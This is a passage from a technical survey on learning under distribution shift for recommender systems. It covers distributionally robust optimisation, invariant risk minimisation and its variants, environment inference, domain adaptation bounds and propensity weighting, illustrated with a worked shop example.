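The term with $L$ covers the part of the shift that lies beyond the set. $\Lambda_r$ is the gap between the worst-case risk and the ordinary risk for the model that is best under $P$. $\Delta$ is the lowest possible risk under $P$ minus the lowest possible risk under $Q^*$, and $\varepsilon_n$ is a finite-data term that falls as $1/\sqrt n$. ERM has a bound of the same form with $r=0$ and $\Lambda_0=0$. Since $\Lambda_r$ is at most $Lr$, the sum of the $L$ term and $\Lambda_r$ is no larger than ERM's as long as $r$ does not exceed the true distance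 $W(P,Q^*)$. Beyond that distance, the $L$ term is zero and only $\Lambda_r$ can grow. The best radius in this bound is therefore never larger than the true distance, which is unknown.

A smaller shift term does not necessarily mean a better model. Li and colleagues give an example with a single adjustable number $x$ between 0 and 1, a loss of $|1-xz|$ and a log in which $z$ is always 1. ERM gives $x=1$, and so does DRO at every radius below 1. If $z$ turns out to be 1.5, both have a loss of 0.5, while $x=2/3$ would have a loss of zero. Increasing the radius from 0 to 0.5 reduces the shift term from 0.5 to zero but raises the price from zero to 0.5.

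Information about the shift has to come from outside the log. Sutter, Krause and Kuhn (2021), in *Robust Generalization despite Distribution Shift via Minimum Discriminating Information*, call learning under an arbitrary unknown shift "hopeless" in general. They assume that the designer knows some fact about the future, such as the average age of future users, and centre their set of distributions on the one closest to $P$ that fits this fact. If future data follow exactly that distribution, the true risk exceeds the robust value with probability at most $(n+1)^m e^{-rn}$, where $n$ is the number of records, $m$ the number of possible cases and $r$ the radius of the set. With 1,000 users, 1,000 items and two responses, there are two million cases, and with ten million records the radius must exceed 3.2 before this bound drops below 1. Their set uses the reversed divergence, so at that radius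 about 96% of future records could be anything that the known fact allows.

The choice of method also depends on what one knows about the shift. Li and colleagues compare DRO with robust satisficing, which sets an acceptable loss instead of a radius, then minimises how fast the loss can rise as the distribution shifts. DRO does better if one knows the size of the shift but not its direction, while robust satisficing can do better if one knows the direction but badly underestimates the size.

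A shop could measure how far its user base moved last year and use that as the radius. Suppose niche users went from 10% to 30%, which gives a radius of 0.154, and the shop is choosing between two models. Model A has losses of 0.2 for mainstream users and 0.6 for niche users, while model B has losses of 0.3 and 0.45. At that radius the worst-case risks are 0.32 for A and 0.345 for B, so DRO selects A, as ERM would. DRO selects B only when the radius is above 0.311, which corresponds to a niche share of 40%. If niche users then reach 50%, A has a risk of 0.40, while B would have had 0.375. If the shop had chosen a radius large enough to select B and no shift had occurred, its average risk would have been 0.315 instead of the 0.24 it would have had with A.

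## What invariant risk minimisation proves

DRO needs a radius, and we cannot determine the right one from a pooled log. IRM instead uses the differences between environments, such as seasons. A pattern that held through two seasons may continue to hold, while one that weakened from the first to the second may weaken further. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues turned this idea into a training method in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019).

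### One predictor for every environment

Suppose the example shop wants to predict whether a basket will contain the stove. It knows whether the customer owns a tent and whether the basket contains the novel. Customers who like camping tend to own tents and buy stoves. The novel and the stove don't appeal to a shared taste, but a holiday promotion sells the novel at half price to anyone who buys the stove.

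The environments are the two Decembers. The outcome is whether a basket contains the stove, and half of all baskets do. The two features are whether a basket contains the tent and whether it contains the novel. A feature matches the outcome when both are present or both are absent. The tent matches in 75% of baskets every year. The novel matches in 90% of baskets in the first December and 80% in the second, when the discount is smaller. Among baskets with the same outcome, the two features are independent. The percentages come from a two-feature model in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021).

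ERM on the pooled data learns a rule based on the novel, which is right 85% of the time. If next year's promotion pairs the novel with another product and the novel matches in only 10% of baskets, this rule's accuracy falls to 10%, while a rule based on the tent is still right 75% of the time. Group DRO has the same problem, because the novel matches in 80% to 90% of baskets in every mixture of the two Decembers.

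IRM splits the model into a representation $\Phi$, which selects or transforms the features, and a predictor $w$, which turns the result into a prediction. It accepts a representation only if one predictor is the best possible in every environment at once. With $R_e$ for the risk in environment $e$, the problem is

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_e R_e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R_e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e.$$

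For squared error and cross-entropy, this constraint means that the average outcome for a given value of $\Phi$ is the same in every environment where that value occurs.

| Features kept | Example basket | Stove probability, first December | Second December | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any | 50% | 50% | Yes |
| Tent | Tent owner | 75% | 75% | Yes |
| Novel | Contains novel | 90% | 80% | No |
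| Both | Tent owner, no novel | 25% | 43% | No |

Of the two accepted representations, the tent gives the lower loss, so IRM keeps the tent and drops the novel.

The argument for expecting the tent to work in future is causal. Arjovsky and colleagues consider every environment that an intervention could produce, as long as the average outcome given its direct causes stays the same and the outcome's noise stays within a finite range. A predictor is invariant across all these environments if and only if it uses only the direct causes. In their example, $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$. Least squares on both features gives $X_2$ a weight of 10/11 in one environment and 20/21 in another. An intervention could set $X_2$ to any value, however large, so any rule with a non-zero weight on $X_2$ has an unlimited worst-case loss. An invariant predictor needs no radius, because the promotion can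 change by any amount without affecting it.

The theorem's protection does not extend to changes in taste. If tent owners lose interest in stoves, the 75% changes. IRM also adds nothing when only the inputs shift, because the full set of features is already invariant and IRM returns the same model as ERM. A change in exposure is a shift of this kind for a model that scores user-item pairs.

### The gradient penalty and the variance penalty

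The IRM problem is bilevel: to check the constraint for one candidate representation, the computer must first find the best predictor in each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a single objective, IRMv1. The representation now outputs the prediction itself, and the predictor just multiplies it by 1:

$$\min_\Phi\ \sum_e\Big[R_e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1}R_e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big].$$

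The gradient measures how fast the loss would change if one scaled all predictions up or down. If the gradient is zero in every environment, no rescaling would lower the loss in any of them.

If we code every yes as 1 and every no as −1 and take half the squared error as the loss, the best predictor that uses only the novel is 0.7 times the novel. Its risk is 0.185 in the first December and 0.325 in the second. The gradient of that risk is −0.07 in the first December, when the predictions are too small in magnitude, and 0.07 in the second, when they are too large. Predicting 0.5 times the tent gives a risk of 0.375 and a gradient of zero in both years. IRMv1 selects the tent-based predictor over the novel-based one only if $\lambda$ exceeds about 24.

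The scaling test is weaker than the original constraint, because errors on different kinds of basket can cancel out. Kamath and colleagues found a case where this reverses the benefit of IRM. Let the tent match in 90% of baskets and the novel in 80% and then 75%. Consider predictions of the form $a\cdot\text{tent}+b\cdot\text{novel}$, and let $c$ be the correlation between novel and stove, which is 0.6 in the first year and 0.5 in the second. The gradient is zero when

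$$(a^2+b^2-0.8a)+c\,b\,(1.6a-1)=0.$$

For this to hold at two values of $c$, both parts must be zero. This happens when $b=0$ and $a$ is $0$ or $0.8$, which gives the two predictors that full IRM accepts. It also happens when $a=0.625$ and $b=\pm0.33$, which gives two predictors that use the novel. These last two pass the test at every value of $c$, so adding environments cannot rule them out. IRMv1 with a very large $\lambda$ selects the one with $b=0.33$ because its training loss is lower.

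| Method | Loss, first year | Loss, second year | Loss when the novel matches in 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, very large $\lambda$ | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

All three methods make the same yes-or-no predictions here and differ only in confidence. That would still matter to a recommender, which compares scores across items. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on an image version of this problem, IRMv1 and ERM performed about equally, so the failure was milder in practice than in theory.

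*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) proposes a different penalty, known as REx. Its simpler form, V-REx, penalises differences in risk between the $m$ environments:

$$\min_f\ \sum_{e}R_e(f)+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(R_1(f),\dots,R_m(f)\big).$$

A second form, MM-REx, extends group DRO by allowing negative weights on environments. With the original percentages, group DRO selects the novel over the tent because the novel's worst risk is 0.325 and the tent's is 0.375. Weights of 2 on the second December and −1 on the first give the novel a risk of $2\times0.325-0.185=0.465$, which is its risk in a year when it matches in 70% of baskets. The tent's risk stays at 0.375, so the tent is now the better choice.

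The relation between features and outcome can be the same in two environments while the risks differ. If tent owners spend the same on average in both years but their spending varies more in the second, the correct prediction has unequal risks, so REx penalises it while IRM does not. However, REx gives some protection when only the inputs shift. Its theorem for linear causal models requires the inputs to include the causes of the outcome, and three distinct interventions on each input. Putting the novel in every basket would be one such intervention, and 64 inputs would require 192.

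Users of IRM and V-REx must choose how strongly to weight each method's penalty. On Colored MNIST, a handwritten-digit task in which shape relates to the label in the same way in every environment but colour does not, V-REx reached 68.7% accuracy in the changed environment, IRM 66.9% and ERM 17.1%. Both IRM and V-REx used settings that Arjovsky and colleagues had selected with the help of the test environment. On four image benchmarks where settings were selected using only training environments, the three methods scored within 1.4 percentage points of one another.

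### How many environments the theorems need

Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under linear assumptions, invariance across the training environments implies invariance across all environments. They assume that the outcome is a linear function of stable hidden variables plus independent noise, and that the observed features are a linear mixture of stable and unstable variables. For $d$ features and a representation of rank $r$ (the number of independent combinations it keeps), the theorem requires about $d-r+d/r$ environments that differ in sufficiently independent ways. With 64 features and a rank of 32, that is about 34 environments.

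*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) gives the exact number of environments IRM needs in a related classification model. In this model, each class's invariant features have the same normal distribution in every environment, while the averages of the $d_e$ environmental features differ between environments. If the observed data are a linear mixture of the two kinds of feature and the environments are not degenerate, IRM's best solution is the ideal invariant predictor if and only if there are more than $d_e$ environments.

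For example, suppose the first December's promotion ties the stove strongly to the novel and weakly to the atlas, with average signals of 2 and 1, and in the second December the averages are reversed. The sum of the two signals averages 3 in both years, so it passes IRM's test and lowers the training loss. A third December with average signals of 1 and 0 would show that the sum is unstable, because its average would fall to 1. Each environment adds one equation that an unstable combination must satisfy to pass the test, and with at most $d_e$ environments some combination satisfies them all.

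For a model with 32 environmental features, the threshold is 33 environments. A shop that treats each quarter as an environment would need more than eight years of logs, and its customers' tastes would have to stay the same throughout.

With non-linear models, even a large number of environments may not help. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only invariant features near the training data and switches to the ERM solution elsewhere. With 64 environmental features and 20 environments, their formulas allow such a predictor to differ from the invariant one on no more than 0.03% of training cases. It nevertheless matches ERM on at least 99.9% of cases in a future environment whose averages lie about 4.4 standard deviations per feature from those in training. IRM's penalty is almost zero for this predictor, so it does little to rule it out. For IRM to work, the training environments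 must therefore roughly cover the future ones, and in that situation Rosenfeld and colleagues expect ERM or DRO to do as well as IRM.

The theorem shows that such a predictor exists but does not guarantee that training will find it. Kamath and colleagues also point out that the construction relies on environments that barely overlap, so the representation can memorise where each one lies. They prove a more favourable result for finite sets of inputs and outcomes. If the probabilities are an analytic function of some underlying setting, such as the size of a discount, almost any two environments identify all the invariant representations. An analytic function is one whose behaviour on any small interval fixes it everywhere. If the function is merely continuous, even infinitely many environments from one part of the setting's range can fail to identify the invariant representations, because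 the pattern may change outside that part.

*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) refines these conditions without removing them, arguing that the diversity of environments matters more than their number. In its linear model, the number of records needed per environment is proportional to $1/(|\mathcal{E}|\gamma^2)$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of environments and $\gamma$ measures how far the unstable features move between them. Doubling $\gamma$ therefore cuts the requirement to a quarter, while doubling the number of environments only halves it. Every unstable feature must also move between environments, since a large change in one leaves the others undetected. Zhou, Li and colleagues also describe problems with only two environments where exhaustive search can find the invariant feature from a manageable number of records, but any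 fast algorithm that found it would contradict an unproved assumption about how hard a related search problem is.

*What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) shows that recovering exactly the direct causes of an outcome requires two separate assumptions. One is needed to rule out invariant sets of variables that omit some causes, and the other to rule out those that include effects of the outcome. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) also has to rule out cases where unstable predictors exactly make up for missing stable ones. *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) shows that two auxiliary environments suffice to recover a causal graph if the causal model is invertible and the environments vary enough. That result concerns causal links between measured variables, whereas Rosenfeld and colleagues study features that the model must first extract from the data.

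Most of these theorems assume unlimited data from each environment. In a finite log, the tent might match in 74.5% of baskets one year and 75.5% the next by chance, and then no useful feature satisfies the exact constraint. Kamath and colleagues perturbed three environments by similar amounts, and only the predictor that always outputs zero passed the exact version of the scaling test. A moderate $\lambda$ tolerates such noise, but the theory does not determine which value to use.

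### When nobody has recorded the environments

Many logs carry no environment labels. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proves that pooled data alone cannot reveal which features are invariant. The shop illustrates the paper's example, because its pooled data fit two accounts with different invariant features. In the first, the tent matches in 75% of baskets every year, and the novel matches in 90% and then 80%. In the second, the novel describes an expedition and appeals to campers, so it matches in 85% of baskets every year. The promotion is now for tents, which match in 80% and then 70%.

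| Which features match the outcome | Account 1, by year | Account 2, by year | Pooled, either account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.675, 0.600 | 0.680, 0.595 | 0.6375 |
| Tent only | 0.075, 0.150 | 0.120, 0.105 | 0.1125 |
| Novel only | 0.225, 0.200 | 0.170, 0.255 | 0.2125 |
| Neither | 0.025, 0.050 | 0.030, 0.045 | 0.0375 |

The pooled columns are identical, so any algorithm that uses only pooled baskets must choose the same features in both accounts and will be wrong in at least one. More records would only make the estimates of the same four numbers more precise. With the years labelled, IRM picks the tent in the first account and the novel in the second. Lin and colleagues show more generally that, for any pooled distribution with unstable features, another process produces the same distribution with different invariant features.

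The tests used two image datasets: CMNIST (Colored MNIST), where shape is invariant, and MCOLOR, where colour is invariant and shape is unstable. The EIIL method infers environments from the errors of an ERM model, and LfF gives more weight to cases that a simple model gets wrong.

| Method | Environment labels | CMNIST test accuracy | MCOLOR test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM given only the invariant feature | No | 72.1% | 85.0% |
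| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| LfF | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |

EIIL matches IRM on CMNIST because it assumes that the ERM model relies on an unstable feature. Colour is the stronger signal in both datasets, so the same assumption leads EIIL to reject colour in MCOLOR, where it is the correct feature.

As a remedy, Lin and colleagues use auxiliary information $Z$, such as the date or location of each record. Their method, ZIN, learns a function $\rho(Z)$ that sorts records into environments. It looks for the split that makes the current features appear as unstable as possible, while the model looks for features that remain stable under every such split. Write $H(Y\mid X)$ for the lowest average log loss with which $X$ can predict $Y$. The method needs two conditions:

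$$H(Y\mid X_v,\rho(Z))=H(Y\mid X_v)\ \text{ for every }\rho,\qquad H(Y\mid X_s)-H(Y\mid X_s,\rho(Z))\ge C>0\ \text{ for some }\rho.$$

The first condition is that, given the invariant features $X_v$, the auxiliary information adds nothing about the outcome. The second is that, for each unstable feature $X_s$, some split of the data reveals that it is unstable. Together with assumptions about the model and the features, these conditions are enough to identify the invariant features. Lin and colleagues show that ZIN fails if either of the two conditions is violated.

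In the shop's first account, the date meets both conditions. Knowing the year does not improve predictions from the tent. For predictions from the novel, it lowers the log loss by 0.010, from 0.423 to 0.413. Since the novel's loss is 0.140 below the tent's, the penalty needs a weight of at least 14 for the tent to be chosen over the novel. In a simulation where an unstable feature matched the label in 99.9% of early records and 70% of later ones, ZIN with the date as $Z$ had a worst-case accuracy of 85.4%, compared with 57.3% for ERM and 85.5% for IRM with the true environments.

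The date fails the first condition if it affects demand directly. Campers may want stoves more in summer, or tastes may drift over the years, and then a useful feature looks unstable. Lin and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained a land-cover classifier on satellite data from outside Africa and tested it on Africa. Using location as $Z$ gave 66.1% accuracy. Using climate variables, which themselves help to predict land cover, gave 62.5%, and ERM gave 58.3%.

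These results raise a problem for recommenders that infer environments by clustering the log, including the causal DPO method of Zhao and colleagues. Lin and colleagues show that the first condition fails when the split can depend freely on each record's features and outcome together. Clustering on features alone can fail too. Suppose the shop clusters baskets by content, and this separates baskets with the novel from those without. Among tent owners, 94% of baskets in one cluster contain the stove, against 35% in the other, so the tent alone looks unstable. The tent and novel together pass IRM's test, because no combination of the two occurs in both clusters. IRM then returns the ERM solution, which depends on the promotion. Clustering might still separate the right environments in a given dataset, but that would depend on an assumption about which patterns vary, which cannot be confirmed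 from the log.

### Assumptions that identify a hidden environment

Later work replaces the missing labels with other assumptions. In *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023) study graph data, such as molecules, without auxiliary information. They assume that every unstable feature changes between environments, and that stable and unstable features never have equally strong links to the outcome. They present this as an answer to Lin and colleagues' example, but both accounts of the shop satisfy the two assumptions, so the assumptions cannot be enough by themselves. The method also needs a helper model that relies on the unstable features. This model supplies the missing information if the engineer has chosen it correctly.

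Other extensions still use some outside information. *Unveiling Invariant and Transferable Latent Factors Across Heterogeneous Environments via ATLAS* (2026) uses auxiliary labels, which must be informative enough to identify the stable factors. This condition is testable if the number of factors is known. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) builds on ZIN, which it describes as assuming that all training environments are mixtures of a fixed number of linearly independent basic environments.

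Wang, Gong and colleagues give the most direct treatment for recommenders in *Conditionally Identifiable Latent-Environment Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Recommendation* (August 2026). They first prove a version of the impossibility result. Suppose a recommender adds a stable score $s$ and an environment-sensitive score $v$. A second model could use $s+v$ as its stable score, keep $v$ as its sensitive score, and combine them differently to make the same predictions. The two models can't be told apart with any amount of logged data, even though the second model's "stable" score changes with the environment.

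The recommender CILER keeps the environment-sensitive preferences, since these may help to rank items, and averages its predictions over the possible environments. To make the sensitive preferences identifiable, it uses observed facts about each user, called the context, and restricts the model in two ways. The hidden environment must follow a distribution from a chosen family, with parameters that depend on the context. Its effect on preferences must follow a polynomial whose coefficients also depend on the context. The theorem shows that the sensitive preferences can then be recovered up to their order and a separate invertible rescaling of each one.

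The theorem requires $mk+1$ contexts whose parameters differ in linearly independent ways, where $k$ is the number of hidden dimensions and $m$ is the number of parameters per dimension. For example, seven dimensions with normal distributions whose means and variances both vary require 15 contexts. The distribution family, polynomial degree and causal order must also be correct. Finally, different preferences must lead to different item scores, and it must be possible to recover those scores from the purchases.

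Wang, Gong and colleagues simulated contexts that met the variation condition and contexts that did not. The average correlation between recovered and true hidden variables was 0.64 when the condition held and 0.55 when it failed. Meeting the condition therefore helped, but much of the hidden structure was still unrecovered, since perfect recovery would give 1.

A further result bounds the loss in use. Let $x$ be the context, $h$ the hidden environment, $p^*(h\mid x)$ its true distribution and $q(h\mid x)$ the model's estimate. With log loss,

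$$R_Q(q)-R_Q(p^*)\le\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p^*(h\mid x)\,\|\,q(h\mid x)\big)\le B\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p^*(h\mid x)\,\|\,q(h\mid x)\big).$$

Here $B$ is the largest factor by which any context becomes more common in use than in the log. If niche users go from 10% of the log to 30% in use, $B$ is 3, so an average estimation error of 0.05 on the log adds at most 0.15 to the loss. This extra loss is measured against a model given the true distribution of environments, and that model may itself have a high loss. Nobody knows $p^*$ outside a simulation, so a shop cannot calculate the bound.

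The bound also assumes that only the mix of contexts changes. New contexts lie outside the log's support and make $B$ infinite. A new promotion aimed at the same customers changes $p^*(h\mid x)$ itself, so the bound does not cover the holiday example unless the context records the promotion. In one of the paper's tests, Wang, Gong and colleagues train on weekday orders from Meituan, a Chinese delivery platform, and evaluate on weekend orders. They treat this as a change in the mix of contexts, which is wrong if users with the same recorded context want different food on weekends than on weekdays.

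## What domain adaptation proves

Domain adaptation needs data from only two domains, whereas IRM needs logs from many environments. The source domain, $P$, provides labelled training data, and the target domain, $Q$, where the recommender will be used, provides inputs without outcomes. For example, a shop that opens a second branch may know who has signed up there before anyone has bought anything.

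### The classical bound

Ben-David, Crammer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, bound the error of a yes-or-no predictor $f$ in the target domain. Write $\mathcal{H}$ for the set of candidate models. For every $f$ in $\mathcal{H}$,

$$R_Q(f)\le R_P(f)+\tfrac12 d(P,Q)+\lambda,$$

$$\tfrac12 d(P,Q)=\max_{f,f'\in\mathcal{H}}\Big|\Pr_P[f\ne f']-\Pr_Q[f\ne f']\Big|,\qquad \lambda=\min_{f\in\mathcal{H}}\big[R_P(f)+R_Q(f)\big].$$

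$R_P(f)$ is the error in the source domain. The divergence $d$ is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of candidate models, between how often the pair disagrees in the source domain and how often it disagrees in the target domain. The joint error $\lambda$ is the lowest sum of source and target errors that a single candidate model achieves.

To prove the bound, let $f^*$ be the model that attains $\lambda$. If $f$ is wrong on a target case, then either $f^*$ is wrong too or the two disagree, so $R_Q(f)\le R_Q(f^*)+\Pr_Q[f\ne f^*]$. The probability of disagreement under $Q$ exceeds that under $P$ by at most $\frac12 d$. In the source domain, the two models can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so $\Pr_P[f\ne f^*]\le R_P(f)+R_P(f^*)$.

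In the example shop, the source is the ten logged pairs and the target is all twenty. We compare two candidate models. The crude model always predicts a purchase and has a source error of 0.2. The matching model predicts a purchase when the item suits the customer's interest, counting the kettle as camping gear. The two models disagree on 20% of the logged pairs and 50% of all pairs, so half the divergence is 0.3. The total variation distance was 0.5 because it also counts differences between source and target that don't affect how often the candidates disagree.

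| Who would buy the kettle | Joint error $\lambda$ | Bound for the crude model | Its true error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campers only | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Everyone | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Nobody | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Readers only | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The shop has the same data in all four rows. A bound of 0.5 that ignored $\lambda$ would be false in the row where nobody wants a kettle.

The shop can use its log to estimate the source error and unlabelled inputs to estimate the divergence. The usual method for the divergence, described in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020), is to train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The fewer mistakes it makes, the larger the divergence. The estimate has a finite-data term that grows with the VC dimension of $\mathcal{H}$, the largest number of cases that the candidates can label in every possible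 way. A linear model on 64 features has a VC dimension of 65. With 10,000 unlabelled cases from each domain and 95% confidence, the term is 1.44, which makes the bound vacuous. With a million cases from each, it is 0.17.

Unlabelled data alone cannot determine $\lambda$, however much there is. A few target labels help, and a second theorem in the survey gives the number at which the old log becomes unnecessary. If $A$ is the sum of half the divergence, its finite-data term and $\lambda$, the best weight on source data falls to zero at roughly $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{H})/A^2$ labelled target cases. For the linear model with $A=0.3$, that is about 720 responses from the new branch.

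### Aligning the two domains

The bound suggests learning a representation $\Phi$ under which source and target inputs look alike, and fitting a predictor on top of it. In adversarial versions, one network is trained to tell the domains apart, and the representation is trained to make that harder. Aligning the domains this way lowers the divergence but can raise the joint error, because the predictor cannot separate cases that the representation has merged.

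Suppose the old branch serves equal numbers of campers, who all want the stove, and readers, who do not. The new branch serves equal numbers of anglers, who all want it, and students, who do not. A model that recognises all four groups can be right everywhere, so $\lambda$ starts at 0. One representation gives campers and anglers the code 1 and readers and students the code 0. Another gives campers and students the code 1 and readers and anglers the code 0. Both make the branches look identical and allow perfect predictions on the old log, so the training objective does not distinguish between them. However, the predictor is right about every new customer with the first representation and wrong about every one with the second, which raises $\lambda$ from 0 to 1.

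Alignment also causes errors when outcomes have different frequencies in the two domains. Customers bought in eight of the ten logged records, but would buy in only eight of the sixteen pairs that involve the first four items. Any predictor that uses a perfectly aligned representation predicts a purchase equally often in both domains. If it does so in a share $p$ of cases, its error rates in the two domains are at least $|p-0.8|$ and $|p-0.5|$, which sum to at least 0.3. The matching model, which uses the original features, makes no errors in either domain.

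Saito (2019) reports in *Offline Recommender Learning Meets Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* that users in Yahoo! R3, a set of song ratings, gave an average of 2.89 stars to songs in the training data and 1.82 to songs drawn at random. A perfectly aligned model has the same average prediction on both sets, so its mean absolute errors on the two sets must add up to at least 1.07 stars.

### Why similar inputs are not enough

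*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) studies three assumptions: the two domains have similar inputs, some candidate model has low error in both, and the relation between input and outcome is the same in both. It proves that the third assumption is too weak to replace either of the first two. If one of those does not hold, any algorithm that uses no outcomes from the target domain can fail, even when the remaining two assumptions hold.

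Adaptation can fail even when the inputs are similar. Suppose the log covers customers with odd account numbers and the shop needs predictions for those with even ones. Each candidate model predicts yes for every account number above some cutoff. The share of odd numbers between any two cutoffs is almost equal to the share of even numbers, so the divergence is close to zero. The relation between account numbers and labels is also unchanged, since no account number occurs in both domains. Suppose too that no odd-numbered customer wants a stove. The even-numbered customers could all want one or all not want one, and the log would be the same either way. Any algorithm will therefore have an error of at least one half on the even-numbered customers in one of the two cases.

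The anglers and students illustrate the other failure. A perfect joint model exists and each group's tastes are fixed, but the old log contains no information about either group.

Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, show that even under very strong assumptions, the number of cases needed can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. This holds even if a small class contains a perfect model for the target. Intuitively, this is because a learner must find out where the two domains overlap. A service with a million users and a million items has $10^{12}$ pairs, and two random samples of 100,000 pairs would usually have none in common. However, most of the required cases can be unlabelled target cases, and the labelled sample can stay at its ordinary size. This favours recommenders that score user-item pairs, because a service can list all its unlabelled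 pairs without collecting more data.

### Ratings as a domain adaptation problem

When a recommender learns from ratings, the rated user-item pairs are the source domain and all user-item pairs are the target domain. The two differ because past recommendations favoured some items and people tend to rate what they like. Statisticians describe the unobserved ratings as missing not at random.

Let $N$ be the number of user-item pairs and $\ell_{ui}$ the loss on user $u$ and item $i$. Let $O_{ui}$ be 1 if the log contains the rating and 0 otherwise, and let $p_{ui}$ be the pair's propensity. The target risk is the average of $\ell_{ui}$ over all pairs. The propensity-weighted estimator, which Schnabel and colleagues used, is

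$$\hat R_{w}(f)=\frac1N\sum_{u,i}\frac{O_{ui}\,\ell_{ui}}{p_{ui}}.$$

The average value of $O_{ui}$ is $p_{ui}$, so the propensities cancel and

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat R_w(f)\big]=\frac1N\sum_{u,i}\frac{p_{ui}\,\ell_{ui}}{p_{ui}}=\frac1N\sum_{u,i}\ell_{ui}=R_Q(f).$$

The estimator is thus correct on average for any model, with no divergence term and no joint error. The cancellation requires exact propensities as well as non-zero ones. It also says nothing about how far a single estimate may lie from the average. If pairs enter the log independently, the variance is

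$$\mathrm{Var}\big[\hat R_w(f)\big]=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{u,i}\ell_{ui}^2\,\frac{1-p_{ui}}{p_{ui}}.$$

A pair with a propensity of 0.5 contributes its squared loss once, and a pair with a propensity of 0.01 contributes it 99 times.

Suppose a log has 1,000 ratings, of which ten have weight 100 and the rest have weight 1. If the losses are independent and equally variable, a weighted average is as precise as a plain average of

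$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_j w_j\big)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}=\frac{(990+1000)^2}{990+100{,}000}\approx39$$

ratings. Half of the total weight lies on ten people's responses. If one of those ten losses changes from 0 to 1, the estimate rises by 0.05, compared with 0.001 in an unweighted average.

Weights can become far larger when the system chooses whole lists. If it picks five items independently, each with a probability of 0.1, the list has a propensity of 0.00001 and a weight of 100,000. Liu et al. (2022) report that exploding weights led to poor policies in a large system that recommends several items at once.

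Many recommenders have no usable propensities. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2022), in *From Intervention to Domain Transportation*, point out that real systems often show an item with a probability of either 0 or 1. Every logged pair then has weight 1, so weighting changes nothing, and the log has no data on the remaining pairs. They also prove that, even with full overlap, the weighted estimate can miss the target risk by an amount proportional to $\sqrt{(D-1)/n}$, where $D$ measures the mismatch between the domains and equals 1 when they are identical.

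They also prove a limit on adaptation for skip-gram with negative sampling, a common way to learn item vectors from data on which items occur together. For this method, the joint error of the best model, $\lambda$, has a lower bound that rises as the co-occurrence patterns of the two domains diverge, even if both domains contain exactly the same pairs. A small $\lambda$ is therefore sometimes impossible.

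### The propensity contradiction

The people who run a recommender seldom know the propensities of ratings, because users decide for themselves what to rate. One standard estimate lets the propensity depend on the rating itself:

$$\Pr(\text{rated}\mid r)=\frac{\Pr(r\mid\text{rated})\,\Pr(\text{rated})}{\Pr(r)}.$$

Suppose the log contains 2% of all pairs and 20% of its ratings are five stars. If users would give five stars to 5% of all pairs, the propensity of a five-star rating is $0.2\times0.02/0.05=0.08$. If the true share is 10%, the propensity is 0.04 and the weight doubles. Nothing in the log shows which share is right, so the shop would have to ask users to rate randomly chosen items.

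Saito and Nomura, in *Towards Resolving Propensity Contradiction in Offline Recommender Learning*, call this a contradiction: propensity weighting is meant for settings with only biased ratings, but it works well only with some unbiased ones. Their alternative adapts the classical bound. For a model $f$, they define the discrepancy

$$\psi_f=\max_{f'\in\mathcal{H}}\Big\{\underset{\text{all pairs}}{\text{average}}\ \ell(f,f')-\underset{\text{rated pairs}}{\text{average}}\ \ell(f,f')\Big\}.$$

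This compares the predictions of two models, so computing it takes neither ratings nor propensities. With $M$ ratings and a loss between 0 and $\Delta$, the target risk satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R_Q(f)\le\hat R_P(f)+\hat\psi_f+2L\,(3\mathfrak{R}_P+2\mathfrak{R}_Q)+3\Delta\sqrt{\frac{\ln(6/\delta)}{2M}}.$$

$L$ is an upper bound on how fast the loss changes with the prediction. $\mathfrak{R}_P$ and $\mathfrak{R}_Q$ are the Rademacher complexities of the candidate models on rated pairs and on all pairs, respectively.

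The bound has no joint-error term, but its proof treats the true ratings as one of the candidates $f'$, so it is valid only if some model in $\mathcal{H}$ predicts every rating correctly. In the shop, with the crude and matching models as the only candidates, $\psi_f$ for the crude model is 0.3 and the first two terms add up to 0.5. If nobody wants a kettle, neither candidate gives the true ratings, and the crude model's true error is 0.6. If $\mathcal{H}$ contains every possible prediction table, the assumption always holds, but $f'$ can then agree with the crude model on all rated pairs and contradict it on the rest. This raises the discrepancy to 0.5 and the bound to 0.7, the same value that total variation gave.

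Saito and Nomura train a matrix factorisation model called DAMF to reduce the first two terms. They use a rival model to find the largest discrepancy, then adjust the recommender to reduce it. They tested DAMF on Yahoo! R3 and Coat. For Coat, 290 paid workers rated coats they chose and then 16 random ones. The errors in the table are mean squared errors.

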